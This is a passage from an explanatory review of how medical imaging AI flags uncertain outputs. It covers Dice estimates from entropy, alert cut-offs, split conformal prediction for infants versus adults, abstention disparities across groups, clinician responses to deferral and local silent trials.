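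Besides a plain average, which is biased towards large structures, Zenk and colleagues list several ways to combine the pixel values, such as using only the least confident patches of the image or, for methods that draw several outlines, measuring how well the outlines overlap. *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2024), a study of heart MRI, estimates the Dice score from the entropy map. With entropy H scaled from 0 to 1, each pixel inside the outline counts as 1 − H correctly included and H wrongly included. Each pixel outside counts as H wrongly left out. The estimate is

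2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly included + wrongly left out).

Suppose an outline covers 1,000 pixels, and the entropies add up to 50 inside it and 50 outside. The estimated Dice score is 1,900 / 2,000 = 0.95. An outline half as wide covers 250 pixels and has an edge half as long, so the entropies might add up to 25 inside and 25 outside, giving 450 / 500 = 0.90. The estimated Dice score therefore ranks the smaller outline as more doubtful, whereas average entropy over the whole image would rank the larger one as more doubtful. The Dice ranking makes sense because a small error along the edge lowers the Dice score more for a small structure. But if the model is confident and wrong, entropy is near zero everywhere and the estimate is close to 1.

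Fischer and Özkan Elsen suggest giving clinicians a range for the ejection fraction instead of an entropy map. VIDS-Seg already produces 20 estimates per patient. If most of them fall between 44% and 61%, a cardiologist can see that the true value might be above or below the 50% limit. But the method pairs outlines of the full and contracted heart at random, so the range could be too wide if errors in the two outlines tend to cancel.

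### Choosing the cut-off

The best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one missed failure does as much harm as 20 unnecessary reviews, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 20. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues instead chose the cut-offs for their hippocampus ensemble to maximize the F1 score, and the ensemble discarded up to 35% of outlines. The F1 score gives missed failures and false alarms equal weight, although few clinicians would do so.

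Suppose a model processes 1,000 children and fails on 150. An alert catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 20% of the good outputs. It flags 120 failures and 170 good outputs, so clinicians receive 290 alerts, and 41% of them are correct. The alert misses the other 30 failures. The next table shows the same alert when failures are rarer.

| Failures per 1,000 | Justified alerts | False alarms | Share justified | Silent failures |
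|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 120 | 170 | 41% | 30 |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% | 2 |

If only ten outputs per 1,000 were failures, the alert could flag only about 1% of good outputs to keep 41% of its alerts justified. A hospital that applies one cut-off to everyone may therefore get mostly justified alerts for infants and mostly false ones for adults, even if the signal works equally well in both groups.

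Published alerts involve the same trade-off. In a chest X-ray test that counted a quarter of all images as failures, the crop-disagreement signal of Mahbub and colleagues caught 10% of failures by flagging 4.3% of images, and 59% of those alerts were justified. Catching 30% of failures lowered that share to 51% and would have meant reviewing about 15% of images. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues cite a quality-control network for fetal brain scans that caught 74% of failures, with 55% of its alerts justified, and another system that flagged up to 48% of cases.

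A model can still make dangerous errors even when most cases are deferred. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on digestive tract images with a different resolution from its training images. Deferring the 75% of cases with the most uncertain outputs raised accuracy on the rest from 68% to 85%. But sensitivity on the remaining cases was only 61%, so the model missed about four in ten of the abnormal ones.

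Some hospitals may have to set the cut-off based on how many reviews their staff can do. Shu and colleagues suggest reviewing the 20% to 25% of chest X-rays whose embeddings change most under rotation, accepting the stable ones, and withholding outputs with low confidence. Reviewing a fixed share keeps the workload predictable, but the hospital will miss more failures if more infants arrive and the share stays the same.

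### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction chooses a cut-off that comes with a guarantee. For a numerical output such as the ejection fraction, it gives an interval that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. For a diagnosis, it gives a prediction set, a list of diagnoses that includes the right one at that rate. The split version works with a finished model:

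1. Collect n calibration patients with known answers whom the model did not train on.
2. Calculate the model's error for each one, here the difference between its ejection fraction and the expert's.
3. Sort the errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up.
4. For each new patient, report the model's estimate plus or minus that error.

Suppose the errors for 19 adults, in percentage points, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 14. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, the hospital uses the 18th smallest error, which is 9. If the model estimates a new patient's ejection fraction at 55%, the interval runs from 46% to 64%.

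The guarantee requires the new patient and the calibration patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their errors is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the probability that it falls in the first 18 is 18/20, or 90%. The proof makes no assumption about how good the model is, and a poor model gets wide intervals.

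A clinic can set an alert for any interval that includes 50%, or any prediction set with more than one diagnosis. In the simplest version, every patient's interval has the same width. To give doubtful cases wider intervals, the software can divide each calibration patient's error by that patient's uncertainty score, calculate the cut-off from these scaled errors, and multiply it by the new patient's score.

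### When the cut-off comes from adults

Suppose the same model's errors on ten infants are 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15 and 19 points. Only five are 9 or less, so the adult interval contains the right answer for 50% of the infants instead of 90%. The infants are not exchangeable with the adults, because their errors are more likely to rank near the top.

An overall check could miss this, just as it can miss a high error rate in a small group. If infants make up 10% of patients or fewer, a hospital could meet its 90% target even if every infant's interval were wrong. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that prediction sets for a collection of skin images met their overall target but included the right answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for ordinary moles.

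### Calibrating each group separately

The most direct fix is to calibrate on infants alone. With the ten infants above, k is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the cut-off is their largest error, 19 points. An estimate of 55% now has an interval of 36% to 74%. This interval reflects how uncertain the estimate is for an infant, but it is too wide to guide treatment.

Calibrating each group separately needs far fewer labels than retraining, but *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a 95% interval still requires at least 19 calibration patients in each group. With fewer, the method gives an infinitely wide interval. Using the largest observed error instead gives an average coverage of n / (n + 1) with n patients, or 83% with five. The guaranteed coverage is also an average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn. For a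 90% target, the true coverage typically varies by about 6 percentage points from sample to sample with 19 infants, and by under 2 points with 300.

Zhong and colleagues audited forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers in two groups of 400 and 658 people. Standard prediction intervals met their coverage target overall, but in 57 of 68 comparisons they contained the true value too rarely for high-risk subgroups. That count apparently includes intervals calibrated separately for each subgroup as well as shared ones, because the shared intervals missed the target by more than a percentage point in at most half of the comparisons reported for one of the two forecasting models. For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, a shared 90% interval contained the true value 87% of the time. Separate calibration lowered this to 56%, because each round had only a few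 such people to calibrate on.

The researchers then pooled calibration errors across rounds and never let a subgroup's interval be narrower than the shared one. This raised coverage for the same people to 91%, with intervals about 1.5 times as wide as the shared ones. Pooling makes better use of scarce cases, but shared intervals can also fail because a subgroup has more large errors than everyone else. A single cut-off for all patients will then be too small for that subgroup, however much data the hospital collects.

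Fischer and Özkan Elsen object that separate calibration requires knowing which group a patient belongs to, and that the model gets no indication when the patient is an infant. But the hospital usually has the date of birth, so it can choose the infant cut-off outside the model. The objection is stronger for traits that nobody records. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require the groups to be known, and notes that earlier methods for improving subgroup coverage often produced much larger prediction sets.

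### Reweighting adults to resemble infants

If a hospital has no labelled infants, it might give more weight to the adults who most resemble them. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration patient by

w(x) = (how common image x is among new patients) / (how common it is among calibration patients).

In a test on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time after a simulated shift. Weighting with the true ratios raised this to 90.8%. A hospital would have to estimate the ratios, which requires many images of infants but no labels.

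The guarantee holds only if every kind of image found among infants also occurs among the calibration adults. Suppose that of 100 adults, 95 have a weight of 0.1 and five unusually infant-like ones have a weight of 10. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 59.5² / 501 ≈ 7.

The 100 adults provide about as much information as seven patients. The method also treats the new patient's own unknown error as infinitely large and gives it a share of the total weight. For an infant with a weight of 10, that share is 10 / 69.5, or 14%. This exceeds the 10% miss rate that a 90% interval allows, so the interval is infinitely wide, which is in effect a signal to defer the infant.

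Reweighting also assumes that a given image means the same thing in both groups, so it can't correct the adult cut-off for an enlarged heart.

### Abstention can widen the gap between groups

Withholding a model's low-confidence outputs usually makes the rest more accurate on average, but some groups may gain little or even lose accuracy. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). In one text dataset, withholding half of all outputs raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. In a dataset of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model withheld more outputs.

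On the chest X-rays, models could use chest tubes and other devices as a shortcut for detecting fluid around the lungs. As the models abstained more often, accuracy for the worst-performing group sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

Jones and colleagues explain the effect with the margin, which is the model's confidence when an output is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero and keeps those with large positive or negative margins. Suppose the margins in three groups follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 1.

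| Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Cases still answered | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Abstention removes most of the errors from the accepted outputs in the first group, but lowers their error rate by only about a fifth in the second. In the third group, the model is wrong more often than right, so its most confident outputs are the most often wrong. False alarms for an enlarged heart in newborns could follow this pattern, because the model may be most confident about the infants with the widest normal hearts.

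To check whether abstention affected groups evenly, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that accepted the same numbers of right and wrong outputs but spread them across groups at random. The real models did substantially worse on the worst-performing group. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate in every group before any abstention, abstaining helped every group, but a hospital that can't retrain its model can't use this remedy.

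*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) compared five uncertainty methods and a baseline on skin lesions. All of them ranked errors well enough to help decide which cases to refer, and they tended to pick out the same ambiguous images. They did not flag cases that systematically misled the model, and the study concludes that moving the cut-off can't fix this. The test set contained three to six malignant lesions for each of two darker skin types and practically none for the darkest, too few to show how well referral works for those patients.

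A score that does recognize difficult groups creates a different problem. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention is not neutral when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. If the system withholds most infants' outputs, infants avoid the model's errors but lose any speed or accuracy it offers, and they may wait longer for a result. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tries to balance accuracy, fairness and clinicians' workload when deciding which cases to defer, without using group membership at the time of diagnosis. It also notes that existing fairness benchmarks for medical imaging omit deferral.

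Equal coverage doesn't guarantee equal benefit either. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports randomized trials with paid volunteers in which prediction sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Calibrating each group separately widened the gap. Difficult groups then got longer lists of possible answers, and longer lists helped people less.

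Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving groups sets of equal size instead. This seems risky for infants, because shortening their lists to match the adults' would leave out the right diagnosis more often. The volunteers were also not clinicians, who could respond to a long list by ordering another test.

### How clinicians respond to a deferral or a warning

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians decide deferred cases as they would have without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states, using written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model was wrong about at least one of three possible conditions. One randomized group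 saw all the predictions, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Of every 100 conditions that needed treating, clinicians missed 11 more after a deferral than when they worked without AI. They may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it was not. The predictions still shown may also have drawn their attention to other conditions.

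The missed-treatment rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that training could help, but the clinicians who had used one were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience with the tool, age and profession. Every clinician treated the cases without AI first, so fatigue could explain part of the increase.

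A real alert would probably do worse. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so their system hid every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones. No signal available at inference time separates wrong predictions from correct ones nearly that well. They also tested withholding the output, whereas many proposed alerts leave it visible beside a warning.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) tested something closer to such a warning. Experts saw blood cell images with the model's prediction and an uncertainty score, and agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty, so agreeing with them didn't always mean ignoring a warning. The study had no comparison without the scores, so it can't show whether they helped.

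In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, another study based on written cases, giving physicians more information about an AI tool didn't significantly change their confidence in their decisions or their opinion of the tool. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory doesn't even settle how a person should best use a prediction set. A message such as "measure this ventricle by hand" at least tells the clinician what to do.

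### Review time and missing specialists

These experiments used written cases or stored images, so they can't show what happens when alerts arrive all day. If each review takes five minutes, the 290 alerts in the first example take 24 hours of work, or 12 minutes per failure found. With ten failures per 1,000 children, the 206 alerts take 17 hours, or more than two hours per failure found.

Clinicians who see mostly false alarms tend to stop taking them seriously, which is known as alarm fatigue. Suppose reviewers correct only 80% of the 120 flagged failures. They then correct 96 of the original 150, and 54 errors reach patients' records, compared with 30 if they had corrected every flagged failure. Lowering the cut-off flags more failures, but it can leave more of them uncorrected if the additional false alarms make reviewers careless.

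Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues note that the benefit for outlines depends on how long it takes to check and correct a flagged one compared with drawing one from scratch.

A general hospital may have no paediatric radiologist or cardiologist available to assess a flagged infant, especially at night, and the clinician on duty may be little better than the model at recognising normal infant anatomy. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 points among physicians. When the reviewer has little training in the task, withholding the output is therefore safer than showing it with a warning, provided the message shown instead makes clear that nobody has yet ruled out disease.

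The hospital also has to decide in advance where flagged cases go. It could send non-urgent images to a children's hospital for reading the next day. A suspected collapsed lung can't wait that long, so the local clinician would have to treat the infant without relying on the AI tool. If neither route is available, nobody can act on the alert, and the hospital has good reason not to run the model on infants.

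### Testing the alert locally

A hospital can use a silent trial to test an alert on its own patients before anyone relies on it. The software runs on new patients as they arrive and records its outputs without showing them to the treating clinicians. According to *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, this phase has received less attention than developing models or testing them in formal clinical studies. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced CANAIRI, an international project to promote this kind of local evaluation.

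Suppose experts label the images of 300 infants and find that the model failed on 45. If the alert flagged 36 of these failures, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The estimated false alarm rate, based on the other 255 infants, has a margin of about 5 points. These margins are narrow enough to tell whether the alert is useful. If the model failed on only nine infants, the margin for sensitivity would be about 26 points, and the hospital would learn little except that failures are uncommon.

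The experts must also check outputs that the alert did not flag, because silent failures are found only there. They can save work by labelling a random sample. In the example of 1,000 children, the hospital could label all 290 flagged outputs and a random 200 of the other 710. If eight of those 200 were wrong, it would estimate 28 silent failures in total, though the true number could plausibly be from 12 to 55.

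The hospital should choose the cut-off on one part of the labelled cases and test it on the rest, because a cut-off tends to look better on the cases used to choose it. The hospital can also use the labelled cases to calibrate a conformal interval and to check whether the alert does better than flagging every infant or picking the same number at random.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes further requirements for US hospitals. An ethics board has to review the trial and decide whether the software counts as a medical device. The researchers have to compare results across subgroups and test the system on difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants. If clinicians already use the model but don't see the alerts, the hospital also needs a rule for telling them promptly when an expert finds a serious error.

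A silent trial can't show how people will respond to an alert. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can measure diagnostic accuracy, speed and technical reliability but can't directly show a reduction in workload. To test this response, the hospital could give its own clinicians stored infant cases with known answers, show the alert for a random half, and count the errors that remain after review, including any the alert caused.
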